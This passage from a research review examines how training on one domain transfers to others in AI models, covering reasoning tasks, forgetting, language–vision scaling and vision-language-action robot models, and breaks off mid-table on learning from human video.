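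In Yang and colleagues' data, mathematics training did not improve logic scores when the model also trained on logic, although it should have if it built general reasoning. A copy trained on mathematics and then logic scored 0.3 points lower on logic than a copy trained on logic alone, and one trained in the opposite order scored 2.1 points lower. All 12 transfers between different domains in the first table are positive, but when the model also trained on the target domain, before or after, only 7 of the 24 results were positive, and the largest gain was 2.5 points. Puzzle scores stayed near 20% whatever else the model had trained on, so lack of room to improve can't explain the result there. Most of the benefit from another domain therefore looks like a one-time gain that training on the target domain would have provided anyway.

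Some of that one-time gain probably comes from learning to answer in the required format, rather than from old or new skill. The original Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.27% on Li and colleagues' Zebra puzzles. After training on code, which has little to do with such puzzles, it scored 31.24%. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 31.50% with no further training. The code training seems to have taught the original model to respond properly, but little about solving Zebra puzzles.

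Learning the answer format can greatly inflate a transfer ratio. Suppose a model loses 15 points on a mathematics test because the software cannot read its answers, and any reinforcement learning fixes this. Mathematics training adds another 10 points of real skill, and logic training adds 2. The measured gains are 25 and 17, a ratio of 0.68, while the ratio for mathematical skill alone is 0.2. Researchers could remove this effect by comparing each trained copy of the model with a copy rewarded only for using the right format.

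GRPO also favours drawing out existing skills, since a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. When Li and colleagues rewarded only complete solutions to hard grid puzzles, training collapsed. Rewarding each correct cell got training started, because the model could then improve on partial success.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, propose a mechanism for the gains that do spread to other domains. They argue that reinforcement learning mainly changes what a model writes at points where it is unsure how to continue, which are often the words that link one step of reasoning to the next. Words that complete a fact are usually more predictable and should change less. Since all kinds of reasoning use the same linking words, better choices at these points could help in every domain. But the method worked less well when they excluded the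 predictable words from training altogether, so reasoning and knowledge aren't fully separate.

The evidence for a general ability comes mostly from Reasoning Gym, where Creus Castanyer and colleagues' model improved by 9.6 points on the 23 kinds of problem that were not games. Basic formatting is a less likely explanation for this gain because the model had already gone through post-training. The same training left its score on recent mathematics competitions unchanged, at 78%. Perhaps almost any training improves a model's mathematics only while easy gains remain.

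### How much depends on Qwen

Nearly all of these results come from one family of models, Qwen. Stojanovski and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Llama model of the same size the same kind of mathematics training. On MATH, a standard benchmark, Qwen's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama's rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%, although Llama trained for longer. The small gap between their starting scores explains little of the difference in improvement.

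Other researchers, cited by Cheng and colleagues, raised Qwen models' mathematics scores by training with random rewards, and even with rewards for wrong answers. These rewards were far less effective on other model families. A rise in a Qwen model's mathematics score after logic training is therefore weak evidence that logic and mathematics have anything in common.

Hu and colleagues disagree that the base model matters. When they repeated their mathematics experiment with Llama, the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics was 5.06 points, close to the original model's 4.94. But outside mathematics, Llama gained 1.41 points while the original model lost 1.81. That difference matters more than the similar gap to a developer who wants to know whether mathematics training will damage a model's other abilities.

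The effect of code training also depends on instruction tuning. Li and colleagues found that, after code training, the base Qwen2.5-7B got worse on four of their five mathematics and puzzle tests, while the instruct version improved on four of the five. They examined the outputs and found that the base model had picked up the rigid format of the code problems, which made its answers to other questions hard to extract.

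None of the trained models has more than 32 billion parameters. The ratios could be quite different for the largest commercial models, which have had far more pretraining and post-training.

### Planning on unfamiliar problems

Few of these tests measure planning directly. Countdown is a small planning problem, because the solver has to find a sequence of operations that reaches a goal. The instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 24.4% of Li and colleagues' Countdown problems before training, and 66.9% after practising Countdown itself. Other training had mixed effects:

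| Trained on | Countdown score | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Other mathematics problems | 35.3% | 0.26 |
| Knights and knaves | 34.0% | 0.23 |
| Code | 22.6% | −0.04 |
| Logic grid puzzles | 2.5% | −0.51 |

Only the first row compares equal amounts of training. The grid puzzles also require the solver to satisfy many constraints at once. During training on these puzzles, Countdown scores rose at first and later fell. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting to the puzzles' fixed format.

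Stojanovski and colleagues put planning in the same group as games and puzzles. Their model improved by only 0.8 points on games after algebra training and lost 0.8 after logic training. It had scored only 8.4% on games before this training, and training directly on games raised its score on a game it had not seen only from zero to 3.3%. Games were so hard for this model that these results are weak evidence about transfer.

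Training that involves sequences of decisions looks more promising. Creus Castanyer and colleagues' model improved from 47.9% to 60.1% on the Reasoning Gym games, which it was not trained on. They also cite an earlier study, lmgame-Bench, in which reinforcement learning on Tetris or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, improved performance on planning problems and a simulated shopping task.

The benefit may not extend to practical work. After the games, their model's score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs real software over as many as 50 turns, and rose slightly on a second set of software tasks. Both changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

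Planning in a long game also depends on abilities other than reasoning. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on the survival game Craftax, where a player gathers materials and makes tools to descend through nine floors. The model earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when it saw the game as a grid of symbols, 3.7% when it saw images, and 0.3% when it got a list of objects with coordinates. The game was the same each time, so the two lower scores reflect trouble understanding the situation more than an inability to plan.

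When the model had only the symbol grid and the conversation history, its score levelled off near 11%, however much reasoning the researchers allowed. The score reached 15.8% when the software around the model also kept a record of plans and landmarks and supplied advice about each floor. Because the record and the advice were added together, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from memory. Each average comes from five games.

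### Learning a rule from examples

ARC puzzles are a fairly direct test of in-context learning. Each puzzle gives the model a few pairs of coloured grids, written as numbers, that follow the same unstated rule. The model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Training on other domains did little to improve the older Qwen2.5 models' performance on ARC. Cheng and colleagues list ARC among the tasks that showed marginal or negligible gains from such training. In Stojanovski and colleagues' experiment, ARC accuracy fell from 6.5% to 4.2% after training on algebra and to 4.3% after training on games.

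Creus Castanyer and colleagues got a different result with Qwen3.5-4B. After training on games, the model's ARC accuracy rose from 38.2% to 52.9% when each answer was limited to about 16,000 tokens (fragments of words). With a limit of 2,000 tokens, accuracy fell slightly, from 5.2% to 4.3%.

Before training, the same model solved 5.2% of the ARC problems with the short limit, 19.2% with a limit of 8,000 and 38.2% with the long one. Some of the increase must come from answers that the shorter limits cut off. But a model that needs thousands of words to infer a rule is using reasoning to learn, so better reasoning should make it a better learner on tasks like this. That would not necessarily help it learn a new language from a grammar book or remember the rule the next day.

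### How new training can erase old skills

When a model learns by updating its weights, training in one domain can reduce its ability in another. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science until it scored 38.3%, then trained it on mathematics, and its science score fell to 25.4%, about what guessing would give. When they trained on mathematics first and science second, the science score reached 40.8%, slightly higher than with science training alone.

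They then tried longer sequences:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate models, one per domain | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% |
| All three mixed together | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% |

The low science score in the third row is due to forgetting. The low logic score arose because the earlier training had made the model worse at learning logic. It can't be due to forgetting, since the model studied logic last. A model's ability to learn can thus depend on what it has already learned, and more prior training doesn't always help.

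Training on a mixture of domains largely avoided both problems. One model trained on a mixture did better on average than three specialists, each tested on its own subject. Cheng and colleagues found that training on all six domains matched or beat training on one, although the mixture contained six times as many problems. However, Li and colleagues found that adding mathematics to a mixture of puzzles and code raised the overall average from 50.9% to 56.6% but lowered the puzzle score from 55.2% to 49.7%.

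Narrow training seems especially risky for a model without instruction tuning. When Li and colleagues trained the original Qwen2.5-7B only on Countdown, its score on HumanEval, a test of short programs, fell from 70.1% to 23.8%. The instruct version lost 3 points. Penalising the model during training for drifting too far from its original behaviour can also limit the damage. Liu and colleagues make this penalty stronger where the model is confident, to protect its factual knowledge, and weaker where it is unsure.

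Some apparent forgetting is only a change in how a model responds to a prompt. Li and colleagues trained the instruct model on knights and knaves logic puzzles with one prompt template, the fixed wording that surrounds each question. After training, the model scored 73.2% on MATH500 with that template and 1.8% with Qwen's usual one. It had kept its mathematical ability, but a researcher who tested it only with the usual template would have concluded that logic training had destroyed that ability.

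## Transfer between language and visual perception

Training on logic puzzles can improve a model's mathematics partly because both kinds of problem are text. Transfer between text and images is harder because a photograph contains details that no caption records. Developers can add images after a model has learned language or train on both from the start, and the choice affects what researchers can learn about transfer.

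### Attaching an image encoder or training on both

The more common way is to attach vision to a finished language model, which researchers call late fusion. An image encoder, a separate network already trained on images, turns each image into several hundred lists of numbers. A small network called a projector then converts these lists into the language model's format. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a typical version in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They first train only the projector, on a million captioned images, and then train the system to follow instructions with 3.5 million examples, about 2 million of which include images. Each image takes up as much of the model's input as 576 word fragments.

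In native multimodal training, one network learns from text and images together from the start. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) cut images into small patches and convert each patch with a single layer instead of an image encoder. *More Than Seeing* (2026) lists other native designs, including Chameleon, which represents images as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and Transfusion, which combines text prediction with image diffusion (learning to produce images by removing noise).

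Some systems are trained only partly from scratch. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains its main network from scratch but encodes images with SigLIP 2, a pretrained encoder that had learned from images paired with text. Language had therefore already influenced the system's vision to some extent before the experiments began.

Late fusion is convenient for studying transfer from language to vision, because researchers can change only the text a language model learns from. Native training lets them study transfer in both directions.

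### A scaling law for two kinds of data

In 2023 it was unclear whether one network could learn several modalities (kinds of data, such as text, speech and images) without getting worse at each. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on this. They measured loss, the error in predicting pieces of the data, so lower is better. For a single modality i, they used an existing formula:

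L(N, Dᵢ) = Eᵢ + Aᵢ/N^αᵢ + Bᵢ/Dᵢ^βᵢ

N is the number of parameters and Dᵢ the number of training tokens. Eᵢ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. For two modalities trained together in equal amounts, they proposed:

L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = [L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)]/2 − C + A/N^α + B/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^β

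The part in square brackets, divided by 2, is the average loss of two separate networks, each with N parameters. C, the synergy term, is the most that information common to both modalities can reduce the loss. The last two terms represent competition. A/N^α is how much fitting both modalities into one network of limited size adds to the loss, and B/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^β is how much learning both from limited data adds. Each pair of modalities has its own values of C, A, B, α and β.

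Because C stays constant while the competition terms shrink, synergy can eventually win. Suppose C is 0.10, the data term is 0.04, and the size term starts at 0.12 and halves whenever the network becomes ten times larger (α of about 0.3):

| Parameters | Size term | Data term | Synergy | Change in loss from joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| 10 billion | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 |
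| 100 billion | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

Aghajanyan and colleagues call the break-even point the competition barrier. In this example, the barrier is at 10 billion parameters. If the data term alone were above 0.10, no network would be large enough to cross it.

For speech and text, their fitted law predicted that reaching the barrier would take the least compute with 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter network on about 50 billion tokens, and it did better than separate speech and text networks, as predicted. They did not run this test for images and text, so 28 billion parameters is not a known threshold for vision.

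The law also compares one network of size N with two networks of size N, which together have twice as many parameters. "Competition" may therefore mean only that the joint network has less capacity for each modality. Because the law averages the two losses, it cannot show which modality helped the other, or whether one improved at the other's expense.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, point out that earlier laws also leave out how much of the data is paired, such as a picture with its description. Those laws include only the amount of data in each modality. In one of their experiments, a small network received four handwritten digits and four spoken ones and had to give four answers. The first answer was in the images, the second was in the audio, and the third was in both. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of a handwritten digit and a spoken one, so neither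 input alone gave any information about it.

Unpaired images and recordings helped with the first three answers but never with the fourth. Performance on the fourth stayed at chance until the network had trained on about 2,900 different pairs and seen pairs about 40,000 times in total, counting repeats. A network that trains on each pair ten times would therefore need about 4,000 pairs. These thresholds come from a network with under half a million parameters and won't apply directly to large models. But the experiment shows why more text might fail to improve a visual task, since some answers depend on a combination of picture and words that text alone never provides.

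### Which one helps the other

More recent experiments have tested the two directions separately, and the evidence that language helps vision is clearer than the evidence that vision helps language. Tong and colleagues trained a network on 520 billion tokens of text and compared it with networks trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video without text slightly improved predictions of ordinary web text, while adding captioned images made them worse. Tong and colleagues attribute the decline to the captions, which differ from ordinary writing, rather than to the images. The video result makes this plausible, but every mixture did somewhat worse than text alone on a second collection of text that was less similar to the training data. Adding visual data can therefore slightly harm language performance even when predictions of ordinary web text don't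 get worse.

In the other direction, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding up to 200 billion text tokens to a fixed 50 billion vision tokens consistently improved image generation. Tong and colleagues think the network probably got better at understanding the prompts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the loss also fell for images generated without a prompt. Scores on questions about images also rose steadily, especially for questions that require knowledge or reading text and charts. But the network with the most text was trained on five times as much data in total as the one with none, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding text helps as much as adding images would.

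Tong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the total at 100 billion tokens. A network trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion of text answered such questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions alone. The transfer ratio for those 80 billion tokens is therefore above 1, assuming that the extra questions helped at all. Adding video or captioned images also worked better than adding more questions, so the benefit may come from variety as much as from language.

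Wu and colleagues estimated how adding visual data to training affects a network's performance on text. They kept the amount of text at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion multimodal tokens, and the average score on 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same. They also calculated that a network trained on 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens needs 16.9% more computation to match the text loss of a text-only network.

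That increase is smaller than the 30% that would be needed if the multimodal data contributed nothing to text. If text-only training takes 1 unit, the mixed network uses 0.899 units for text and 0.270 for multimodal data. The 0.270 units therefore replace 0.101 units of text training, or about 0.37 units per unit of multimodal training. With 10 multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens, each unit replaces about 0.5. Training on text is still the more efficient way to improve performance on text, and some of the replacement may come from text in the multimodal data, which includes captions and illustrated documents.

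The same study has the best evidence that vision can improve a specific language skill. Networks trained with images did better on written puzzles about mazes and maps, and their advantage grew with network size, up to 3 billion active parameters. The text that came with the images could again be responsible for the improvement. *More Than Seeing* has a better design for checking this because it keeps the associated text the same across conditions.

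Tong and colleagues estimate that as an ordinary network grows, the best amount of visual training data rises faster than the best amount of text. Compared with a network of 1 billion parameters, the ratio of visual data to text should be 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters and 51 times higher at 1 trillion. A mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts, narrows this difference. In one such network, they found that most experts specialised in text, while experts for images or for both became more common in the later layers. Language and vision therefore seem to share only some of the network.

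### Visual ability from text alone

Han and colleagues investigated how much a language model's training on text contributes to its later visual ability. Most of their models had 3 billion parameters, learned from 30 billion tokens of text, and differed only in the kind of text used. They then gave each model the same image encoder and visual training, and tested it on 16 benchmarks.

They sorted the benchmarks into four categories. "General" questions and questions about text and charts mostly require perception. "Knowledge" questions, such as science problems with diagrams, and "vision-centric" questions, such as counting and visual puzzles, require more reasoning.

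Visual scores rose as the proportion of text involving reasoning (code, mathematics and science) increased to about 75%. Text describing how things look helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off. In a finer search over 30 mixtures, the best had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. It scored 32.7% on average and the worst scored 30.7%, so the choice of text made little difference within this range. All training used a single random seed, so a difference this small is uncertain.

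Han and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning comes mainly from text, while perception depends more on the encoder and the visual training. Reasoning text improved scores on reasoning-heavy tests with all three encoders they tried, but its effects on perception were inconsistent. Removing the perception examples from the visual training lowered scores most on perception-heavy tests, while removing the reasoning examples did less damage. But there were 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning examples, so removing the perception examples took away three times as much data.

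Correlations across 105 of the 3-billion-parameter models provide some support for treating perception and reasoning as separate abilities. The two perception categories correlated at 0.37 and the two reasoning categories at 0.33, while correlations between perception and reasoning were very weak or slightly negative. These weak correlations meet the discriminant criterion, but tests of a single ability should correlate more strongly than 0.37.

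Their largest experiment fits the theory less well. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One used the mixture that had worked best for language, with about 33% reasoning text, and the other used a mixture with about 52%:

| Visual tests | 33% reasoning text | 52% reasoning text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.9% | 49.6% | +2.7 |
| Text and charts | 21.5% | 23.6% | +2.1 |
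| Knowledge | 28.4% | 29.0% | +0.7 |
| Vision-centric | 46.3% | 46.6% | +0.3 |

The last two rows show the smallest gains, but they should show the largest if reasoning text mainly improves visual reasoning. With only one model of each kind, this could be chance, but it's a good reason to treat the division between perception and reasoning as a hypothesis.

Post-training on text may help with images too. Han and colleagues cite several 2025 studies in which reinforcement learning on language improved reasoning about images. This may be because, once a model has correctly read the lengths and angles in a geometry diagram, the rest of the problem is much like a written one. Better reasoning would help less if the model misread the diagram.

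A better language model can also raise scores on some visual tests without any improvement in vision, because it can guess more answers from the question alone. For example, a model can often guess the colour of a banana without using the photograph. Ma and Narayanan estimated that in VQA-v2, a large set of questions about photographs, the question alone provides about 89% of the information about the answer that their network could learn from the question and image together. Their network used an older encoder, and a better one would get more from the image.

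### Whether text and image models converge

One explanation for transfer from text to vision is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. A representation is the list of numbers that a network produces internally for an input. According to the hypothesis, networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and learn from more varied data, even if some learn from text and others from images, because both kinds of data reflect the same world. For example, lighthouses and cliffs appear together in photographs and in writing, so either kind of network could learn that they are related.

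Han and colleagues measure this similarity with Huh and colleagues' method. Suppose there are 1,000 captioned photographs, one of which shows a lighthouse. The method selects the 20 photographs whose representations in a vision network are most similar to the lighthouse photograph's, and the 20 captions whose representations in a language model are most similar to its caption's. If five of the selected photographs have their captions selected too, the overlap is 5/20, or 0.25. The alignment score is the average overlap across all 1,000 photograph-caption pairs. By chance, it would be about 0.02.

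There are several objections to treating such scores as evidence of one shared picture of the world. Captions omit much of what is in a photograph, such as exact positions and textures, and a language model cannot learn information that its text never contained. Two networks could also agree about close neighbours but disagree about everything else. For example, both could group lighthouses with cliffs but differ on whether lighthouses are more like cats or cars. Finally, one of the three vision networks that Han and colleagues use, CLIP, learned from images with captions, so some of its similarity to language models comes from training on text.

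Their results are mixed. Alignment generally rose with the proportion of reasoning text, but it peaked at 75% and fell when the model was trained on reasoning text alone. They suggest that a model trained only on reasoning lacks the vocabulary to connect abstract structure with visible things. Convergence would help explain why a small projector is enough to connect a vision encoder to a language model. But convergence alone would not make the model good at perception, because the encoder still determines which visual details reach the language model.

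### Verbal and visual scores in the same models

In *M3GIA*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to study the structure of abilities in models that accept both text and images. They wrote or collected 1,800 multiple-choice questions in six languages, two thirds of them with images, and based the scoring on five abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. They tested 24 models and 480 people. GPT-4o scored 79.6% on reading and writing, slightly above the human average of 78.1%, but only 46.3% on visual processing, where people averaged 81.1%.

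Models that were better at reading were usually also better at visual processing, with a correlation of about 0.88 between the two scores across the 23 models in the published table. Part of this correlation comes from the test's design, since 15 of every 40 reading questions are about comics and also count towards the visual score. The wide range of models, from small open ones to the best commercial systems of the time, raises the correlation further.

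Song and colleagues argue that the AI models' abilities are structured like people's. They fitted a factor model to the human answers in each language and used it to calculate a general score for each AI model. This score accounted for at least 93% of the variation in overall accuracy. However, almost any sum that gives positive weight to all five abilities would track overall accuracy closely. Comparing the structures would require fitting a factor model to the AI scores as well, and 24 AI models are too few to do that reliably.

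The relationship between language and visual ability can look very different among similar models. Han and colleagues trained 11 models of the same size on the same amount of text, gradually increasing the share of reasoning text from one model to the next. Language and visual accuracy correlated at about −0.62 across these models, although each varied by only about one percentage point. The apparent trade-off did not hold for the two 7-billion-parameter models, where the one trained on more reasoning text was slightly better at both.

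AI models show a similar gap between verbal and visual scores on human intelligence tests. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* in which Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 models an IQ test first published in 1996. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. On the usual IQ scale, a score of 125 is higher than about 95% of people's, and 103 is higher than about 58%. Every model scored zero at counting shapes hidden in an overlapping pattern.

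The models in that study include GPT-4 and Bing Chat, which are now several generations old, so the 22-point gap does not measure current systems. Newer models can still perform differently on text and images, as shown by the results described earlier for GPT-5 on hidden tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol in Craftax. Those comparisons are more informative than separate verbal and visual IQ sections because the underlying task stays the same, although in Craftax the model did even worse with one written format than with images.

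## Transfer from language and vision to physical manipulation

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it difficult even when it needs little computation.

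The OECD's 2025 ratings fit this pattern. The OECD rated the most advanced language models at about level 3 of 5 for language, and the best robots at level 2 for manipulation and roughly level 2 for robotic intelligence (carrying out tasks autonomously). Putting toy blocks into a container is a level 2 manipulation task, and setting a table is level 3. Each domain has its own scale, so the one-level difference does not measure how far robots lag behind language models. The manipulation rating also has much less evidence behind it. Language has thousands of tests, while the OECD's expert found 11 benchmark tasks for the lower levels of manipulation and no benchmark that fully covered the top two.

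### Data, hardware or computation

Manipulation might lag behind language because robots have too little training data, because their hands and sensors are too crude, or because controlling a body takes different computation from answering questions. Training on text and images could make up for some of the missing data, but it can't improve the hardware, and it would help less if control needs quite different computation.

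Robot data is scarce. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) used demonstrations collected with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen, and they doubted that robot data would match the scale of the web soon. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. If each recording lasted 30 seconds, the collection would total about 8,300 hours, less than one robot would record in a year of continuous work.

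Hardware can't be the main obstacle when a model fails at the tasks in these collections. People produce much of the data by operating robots remotely, so a person has already done the task with the same gripper, although perhaps with a better view. Touch and dexterity may still be decisive for tasks that operators cannot do remotely, but those tasks would rarely appear in the data.

Control also requires precision over many steps. Suppose a robot chooses five movements a second for 20 seconds, and each one has a 1% chance of an error it cannot recover from, such as knocking over a glass. Its chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Control may also require different visual information than describing a scene does. A robot needs the exact angle of a cup's handle to grasp it, but not to tell someone what is on the table.

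### From an image and an instruction to a movement

RT-2, from Google DeepMind, is a vision-language-action model made by training a vision-language model further on robot data. An image encoder processes a picture from a camera, and the instruction enters as a text question, such as what the robot should do to pick up the can. The language network processes both together and predicts what comes next, as it would when writing an answer.

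The answer is eight whole numbers: one for whether the robot should stop, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for how far to open it. Software converts these numbers into a command, the robot moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats. Apart from the stop signal, each number has 256 possible values. If the gripper could move up to 10 centimetres either way in one step, neighbouring position values would be slightly less than a millimetre apart.

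The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran on remote servers and produced only one to three movements a second. Later models produce several movements at once. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, does this. The model first generates a short sub-task in words, such as picking up a spice bottle. A small additional network, the action expert, then outputs a sequence of movements for that sub-task. The action expert uses flow matching, which starts from random values and adjusts them in steps until they form a plausible movement.

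Models of this kind learn mostly by imitation. Developers train them to predict, from the image and the instruction, what a demonstrator did next.

The image encoder and the language network come from the original vision-language model, where they learned how objects look and what words mean, but not how a particular robot moves. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) points out that robot data therefore has to teach both which movement to make and what the numbers describing a movement mean in the physical world. In the paper's experiments, ordinary vision-language models could manipulate objects with no robot training once they were given an explicit account of what the available movements do. Some of what looks like missing motor skill may therefore be unfamiliarity with the robot's commands.

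### The claims of 2023

Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) trained PaLM-E, a model with up to 562 billion parameters, on text, images and robot tasks together. It did better than models trained on individual tasks, and could learn some robot tasks from a handful of examples. But PaLM-E produced its plans as text and separate programs moved the arm, so the positive transfer was to planning for robots, not to handling objects. The joint model also had more kinds of training data than the single-task models, so the comparison does not show whether text and images helped as much as additional robot data would have.

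RT-2 used one network for both understanding and movement. In tests totaling about 6,000 trials, it could follow instructions that required knowledge missing from its robot data. For example, it could put an object on a particular number or icon, or pick up the smallest object. When it reasoned in words first, it could choose a rock to use as a hammer.

Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier model trained on the same robot data. RT-1 had 35 million parameters and the largest RT-2 had more than 1,500 times as many, so RT-2's advantage could come from web data, size, or both. Web training changed which objects RT-2 picked up and where it put them, but Brohan and colleagues state that its physical skills remained limited to those in the robot data.

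*Open X-Embodiment* studied transfer between robots. According to the summary in *HOST* (2026), models trained on data from many kinds of robot did better than models trained on data from one. This is transfer within manipulation, which could happen even if language contributed nothing.

### What language and vision training contributes

A better control keeps the network and the robot data the same and removes only the earlier training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, did this in simulation with three vision-language models. They added less than 1% more parameters to each model so it could output movements, and trained each one on robot data twice, once from its existing weights and once from random ones.

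| Model | Calvin, pretrained | Calvin, from scratch | SimplerEnv, pretrained | SimplerEnv, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 1.38 | 48.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 1.77 | 46.8% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 1.13 | 55.3% | 14.5% |

Calvin scores are the average number of tasks, out of five, that the model completed in a setting it had not seen in training. SimplerEnv scores are success rates on four tasks, such as picking up a carrot and stacking cubes.

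Pretraining more than doubled every score, which is good evidence that language and vision training helps with manipulation. The size of the benefit is less certain, because a network with billions of parameters usually learns badly from random weights when it has little data, and a small network designed for control might have done better. The experiment also removes language and vision training together, so it can't show what each contributed. It doesn't give a transfer ratio either, because that would require as much robot data as there was text and image data.

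Zhang and colleagues compared nine vision-language models and found that the better ones were not reliably better at controlling robots. On the Calvin benchmark, models that were better at answering questions about images also tended to do better at manipulation, but there was no apparent relationship on two other benchmarks, SimplerEnv and Libero. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, scored lowest on Calvin and highest on SimplerEnv.

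The manipulation benchmarks are also inconsistent with one another. Across the nine models, the published scores on Calvin and SimplerEnv correlate at about −0.67, and Libero's correlations with the other two are weak, at −0.20 and 0.17. These tests fail the convergent criterion, so they cannot establish whether manipulation as a single ability correlates with language or vision. Some of the inconsistency is probably noise, because each SimplerEnv score comes from 96 attempts and has a standard error of about 5 points, while the nine scores range only from 45% to 60%.

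Larger models did not consistently do better either. A Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion parameters did slightly worse on all three benchmarks than one with 2 billion, but the larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, so this is not a good test of scale. *ScaleVLA* (2026) has since scaled this kind of model to 552 billion parameters.

Teaching a model facts about manipulation did not improve its control of the arm. Before the robot training, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL extra practice at related tasks, including pointing to locations, judging distances and answering questions about robot recordings. Pointing improved by about 20% and answers about robot recordings by 60%, but none of the resulting models did better on Calvin than the original, and most did slightly worse.

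The main difficulty seems to be in vision. When Zhang and colleagues kept the image encoder fixed during robot training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on the Calvin benchmark fell from 3.86 to 2.86, and PaliGemma's fell from 3.51 to 0.50. Keeping the word embeddings fixed, the table that converts word fragments into numbers, made little difference. They concluded from this that the language part matters less, but they did not test keeping the language network itself fixed.

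The encoder might have needed training only because simulated images were unfamiliar to it. In a test of this explanation, Qwen3-VL-4B was first trained to predict robot movements from real photographs, then trained for SimplerEnv with the encoder fixed. Its success rate was 27.6% without the preliminary training, 28.0% when that training changed only the language network, and 45.7% when it also changed the encoder.

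So the encoder had been missing information that matters for control, even in real images. This supports the idea that manipulation needs different processing from answering questions. But robot data supplied much of the missing information, so the shortage of robot data and the need for different processing are partly the same problem.

### Finding the right object and grasping it

A robot can fail because it misunderstands the instruction or because it drops the object, and a single success rate does not distinguish the two. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated these failures in an independent test of models from several developers. In each of 50 simulated tasks, the study recorded whether the gripper came close to the right object, whether it grasped the object, and whether the robot completed the task.

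| Model | Reached the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, trained on one robot dataset | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| π0, pretrained on many robots first | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

All of these except Octo are built on vision-language models. The best of them reached the right object in nine out of ten attempts but completed fewer than half of the tasks. Knowledge of what words and objects mean thus seems to transfer more easily than skill at handling objects. Fang and colleagues also found that the models generally grasped a cola can, which was absent from the robot data, more easily than a carrot, which was common in it.

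Their measure of understanding is generous, however, because an attempt counts if the gripper comes near the right object at any moment, and many scenes contain only the object to move and the place to put it. In a harder version, the carrot was described as a rabbit's favourite vegetable, and a toy rabbit was placed on the table as a distraction. On tasks that combined common sense with distractions, the best model reached the right object only 55.0% of the time.

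Octo's low scores suggest that vision-language training also helps with grasping. Octo grasped the right object in about a third of the cases where it reached it, compared with about three quarters for the best version of π0. But Octo is also much smaller, with 93 million parameters, and had no additional training on the dataset used for the test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vision-language training.

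Details that should not have mattered also affected motor skill. When only the place where the robot had to put an object changed, the success rate for grasping the object varied by as much as 40%. A person would normally grip a carrot equally well whether it was going on a plate or a keyboard, but in these models a change in the scene can disrupt a movement that the robot otherwise performs well.

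### Learning from people and other robots

Videos of people could provide more data. Kareer and colleagues had people wear cameras on their heads and wrists while doing household tasks. Software tracked their hands and treated each palm roughly as a robot's gripper. They collected three hours of video for each of three tasks and five hours for a fourth. They then trained π0.5 on equal parts of this video and robot data from similar tasks, and compared it with a copy trained only on the robot data.

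| Task | New element shown only by people | Robot data only | Robot data and human video |
|---|---|---|---|
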